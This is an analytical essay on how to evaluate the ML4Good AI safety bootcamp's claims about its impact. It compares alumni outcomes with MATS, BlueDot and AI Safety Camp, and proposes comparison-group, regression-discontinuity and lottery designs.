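MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes in 2024, and 78% of the 72 who answered were working on alignment. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* breaks this down into 49% who were working or interning on alignment or control and 29% who were doing alignment research independently. Even these fixed categories leave some doubt, because independent research could be a funded project or something much less substantial. But MATS published the split and quoted alumni describing their work, including a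 postdoc on unrelated topics who thought about alignment in their spare time. EffiSciences published no such detail about its 16.

EffiSciences' horizon of "the coming months" was also too short to catch people who later lost interest, or students who later found jobs.

### People who were already on their way

ML4Good looks for people who are likely to enter the field. In its call for the autumn camps, *ML4Good Summer 2026 Bootcamps*, it asks for applicants who want to "accelerate" their next step. The legal seminar that Hernandez co-led is a partial exception because it was for newcomers.

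BlueDot's figures show how much this can matter. BlueDot Impact credited the course with only 20 of the 105 people added to the field between 2022 and 2024. It compared their survey answers with the career plans they had described in 2022, and concluded that the other 85 would have been working on AI safety anyway, though it believed the course had helped them have an impact sooner. Plans written before a course are useful because nobody can revise them in hindsight, but they are still a rough guide. Some people would have failed to carry out their plans, and others might have entered the field without planning to after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

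The table compares these results with the 2023 estimate. The percentages for BlueDot's credited share, the MATS minimum and ML4Good are calculated from the published figures.

| Programme | People | Later in the field | Credited to the programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML4Good, first two French camps | 36 | 44% "highly involved" | 7.4 full-time equivalents, or 21% |
| BlueDot, 2022 course | About 330 | 37% roughly full-time | 20 people, or 6% |
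| AI Safety Camp, camps 4–6 | 101 | – | 5–10% |
| MATS, first four programmes | About 157 | 78% of respondents, at least 36% of alumni | No overall estimate |

ML4Good's share is two to four times as high as the other two. Part of the gap arises because EffiSciences counted effort, including study, while BlueDot and Arb counted people. A residential camp may also do more for each participant. Someone commenting under *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)* thought that camp's main benefit had been social encouragement, which would work far better in person than online. EffiSciences' own theory of kickstarting is similar. But a programme that claims a much larger effect than its peers should explain how it reached its estimate, and EffiSciences did not.

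If ML4Good, like BlueDot, had caused about one in five of its successes, it would have been responsible for three of the 16 highly involved participants, at a cost of nearly €11,000 each on EffiSciences' narrow budget. This is only an illustration, but it shows how strongly the cost per participant depends on a judgement about ML4Good's influence that nobody outside the team could check.

### One career, several claims

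The project manager who wrote *Experience report ML4Good AI Governance Bootcamp Lyon May* first learned of AI governance as a career from a book by 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, and found the camp on its job board. They were then applying to the Talos Fellowship. If they end up in EU AI policy, 80,000 Hours, ML4Good and Talos could each report it as a success.

All three claims could be right if the writer needed each programme. But a funder who adds the claims together counts one career three times. Dividing each programme's budget by its own successes then understates what the career cost, because producing it took a share of all three budgets. ML4Good's list of alumni destinations has this problem because it includes MATS and Pivotal, which are training programmes that report their own successes.

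For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay looked up 647 alumni and current participants of nine fellowships. More than 10% had gone on to another fellowship, which gives some idea of the overlap between programmes. About 80% of alumni were still in AI safety, a result Clay calls preliminary. Clay left out ML4Good, presumably because the dataset covers "late stage" fellowships that could lead straight to a job. The dataset therefore cannot show ML4Good's success rate, but matching it against ML4Good's attendance records would show how many people had attended both ML4Good and at least one of the nine fellowships.

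Clay did not estimate how many of these people would have entered the field without a fellowship, and was looking for collaborators to work on that.

### Success lists without a total

ML4Good's calls name impressive employers without saying how many alumni work there or how many ML4Good has lost track of. The MATS survey shows how much missing alumni can matter. Of those who responded, 78%, or about 56 people, were working on alignment. But only 46% of alumni responded, which implies about 157 alumni in all. If none of the alumni who didn't respond were working on alignment, the share falls to 36% of all alumni.

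The true share was probably somewhere between the two, since people who have left a field have less reason to answer a survey about it. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* contains a small hint of this. One respondent in its main data was working on AI capabilities, which means making AI systems more powerful. An erratum mentions two more, who answered only in September 2024, after the period covered by the statistics. Three people are too few to show a pattern, but late respondents may well differ from prompt ones.

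MATS ran another survey in 2025, with 123 respondents. *Where do MATS alumni go?*, an analysis of the survey, warns that the responses come disproportionately from engaged and successful alumni, and that alumni's views of what MATS did for them are subjective. The same would apply to any ML4Good survey, but if the response rate is known, readers can at least work out the minimum, as above.

### The 2026 audit

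In 2026 an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety audited 17 of the field's talent programmes and posted the results on the EA Forum. The audit included MATS, BlueDot, AI Safety Camp and Talos, but not ML4Good.

None of the 17 audited programmes had published a comparison group or any follow-up of rejected applicants, and none had fixed its outcome measures before a cohort began. Two gave the response rate for their survey, two published caveats beside their main figure, and one gave a full cost per outcome. By its own account, ML4Good's new assessment meets three of these five standards. At most one of the 17 could have met three, because none met the first two and only one published a full cost.

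The auditor also pointed out that a placement adds to the field only if the person would not have got there anyway and the employer would not have found someone equally good. No audited programme had published evidence on the second condition, and ML4Good's lists of employers provide none. Programmes could ask hiring managers who else was in the final round. This condition matters more for junior researchers than for senior staff, because research programmes will turn out 2,000 to 2,500 fellows in 2026, according to an estimate the auditor cites, while the field remains short of mentors and experienced managers. That gives some support to ML4Good's shift towards mid-career professionals.

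In the discussion of the post, a co-leader of MATS objected that the programme exists mainly to get strong people into the field faster, so asking whether they would have arrived anyway misses much of its value. The auditor replied that a programme can measure speed too, by comparing how long admitted and rejected applicants take to find a first role. This comparison would suit ML4Good, which also promises to get people into the field faster.

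The MATS co-leader added that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS in detail without publishing the results, and had probably done the same for its other large grantees. Others argued that a grantmaker choosing between applications is not measuring what a programme caused. They also noted, rightly, that nobody else can check an unpublished analysis.

Someone who had helped select ML4Good participants raised a harder objection. In their rough judgement, the best three people in a cohort of 15 often achieve more than the other 12 combined, and the camp is mostly run for those three. Comparing people who were narrowly accepted with people who were narrowly rejected would not measure the camp's effect on them. The auditor replied that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. That is plausible, but it is a guess, and whether those applicants need the camp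 is the point in dispute. If the camp brings even one exceptional person into the field who would have done something else, a count of alumni in AI safety jobs will badly understate its value.

### The funder's argument

*The case for AI safety capacity-building work* was written by a member of the Coefficient Giving team that funds such programmes, including ML4Good, whose two-year grant Good Ventures lists under the same capacity-building budget. Its argument starts from the claim that someone who persuades an equally talented friend to spend a career on AI safety adds a whole career's work, which is probably more than they could have done themselves in the time the persuading took. This holds only if careers are reasonably easy to influence.

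The main evidence for this comes from surveys in 2020 and 2023. In 2023, the team asked 329 people who worked, or seemed likely to work, on global catastrophic risks to name the four biggest influences on their careers. The team did not suggest any answers, yet 60% named a programme or organisation that it was funding. University groups came first, with 25%, followed by 80,000 Hours, with 20%.

The survey is decent evidence that organised efforts affect careers. It is much weaker evidence about how often they succeed, because it left out people who attended the same programmes and went into something else. It also cannot show whether respondents would have entered the field anyway. Only seven respondents named either of Redwood Research's two bootcamps, one of which was the model for ML4Good. Few people had attended those bootcamps, so the low number does not mean that they were ineffective.

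The post also includes eight career stories. In one, a student who planned to spend three days in the San Francisco Bay Area was offered a teaching assistant job at Redwood's bootcamp, stayed for six weeks and then became an intern there. ML4Good's figures count only participants, so they would not include a career like this one. Another contributor, who had held a fellowship and a grant, would probably have reached AI governance eventually but became useful much sooner. The grantmaker presents all this as a personal view and admits having no rigorous way to compare field-building with direct work on AI risk.

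### A comparison that ML4Good could run

ML4Good interviews about 40 applicants for each camp and rejects about 20 of them. Suppose it checked both groups 18 months later and found 20% of the admitted applicants working in AI safety, compared with 10% of those rejected. For one camp, that would be four people compared with two.

The standard error gives the typical size of the difference that chance alone produces. For groups of *n* people it is:

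√(0.2 × 0.8 / *n* + 0.1 × 0.9 / *n*)

With 20 people in each group, the standard error is 11 percentage points, slightly more than the 10-point difference itself, so a single camp cannot show whether there is an effect. With 240 in each group, the standard error falls to 3.2 points, about a third of the difference, and chance would rarely produce a gap that wide. If CeSIA is right that ML4Good reaches 250 people a year, one year's intake would be enough to detect a difference of that size, but not a smaller one, such as 15% against 10%.

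ML4Good could find most of these outcomes on public career profiles, which would avoid the problem of unanswered surveys. It would need applicants' consent, or another legal basis, to use their data this way. Commenters on the audit also recommended publishing the outcome measures in advance and having someone classify the careers without knowing who had attended. Otherwise a programme could run the study privately and publish it only if the result was good.

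Even then, the camp would not have caused the whole 10-point difference. Interviewers choose the people with the most convincing plans, who are more likely to enter the field with or without a camp. If 17% of the admitted group would have entered the field anyway, the camp added only three points. Larger groups would make the estimate of the difference more precise but would not remove this bias.

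Detailed information about applicants can make estimates of a programme's impact more accurate. *Experimentally Validated Digital Twins* (Chetty, Fogel and colleagues, 2026) estimated the effects of American job-training programmes by predicting what participants would have earned without them. Its estimates closely matched the results of 37 randomised trials, whereas earlier estimates of this kind had often disagreed with trials. The study used tax records for every American adult, with long work histories. ML4Good may receive well over a thousand applications a year, but each contains far less information. It could adjust for obvious differences between applicants, such as previous courses and jobs, but hardly for motivation.

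Another option, called regression discontinuity, is to compare only applicants who scored just above or just below the cut-off. A 15-minute interview cannot rank people finely, so those near the line should be much alike. The ML4Good selector who objected to the audit agreed, but explained that the programme sometimes admits everyone above a fixed standard instead of filling a set number of places. The method also works with a fixed standard, but it would be hard to get enough people. With five on each side of the line at every camp, ML4Good would need 48 camps to reach 240 in each group, probably more than it has ever run. The auditor therefore suggested pooling data from several programmes.

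Allocating places by lottery would give the clearest evidence of impact. Athey and Palikot (2022) studied two programmes that help women in Poland move into technology jobs. Both had more applicants than places, so the researchers allocated the places at random. One programme, which offered mentoring, raised the chance of getting a technology job within four months from 29% to 42%. The researchers could attribute the difference to the mentoring because they had assigned it at random.

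ML4Good could admit its ten strongest candidates as usual and draw lots among the next 20 for the remaining ten places. Each camp would then add ten people to the group admitted by lot and ten to the group turned away, and 24 camps, about two years' worth at the planned pace, would bring each group to 240. Commenters worried that a lottery would be unfair to good applicants, and the MATS co-leader did not want to weaken any cohort when very powerful AI might be only a few years away. Both problems would be small for ML4Good if its ranking of borderline candidates is mostly noise, and it could tell applicants about the draw beforehand. The comparison would exclude the ten strongest, including the few who may matter most. For them, ML4Good could at least compare their later careers with the plans they described before the camp, as BlueDot did.
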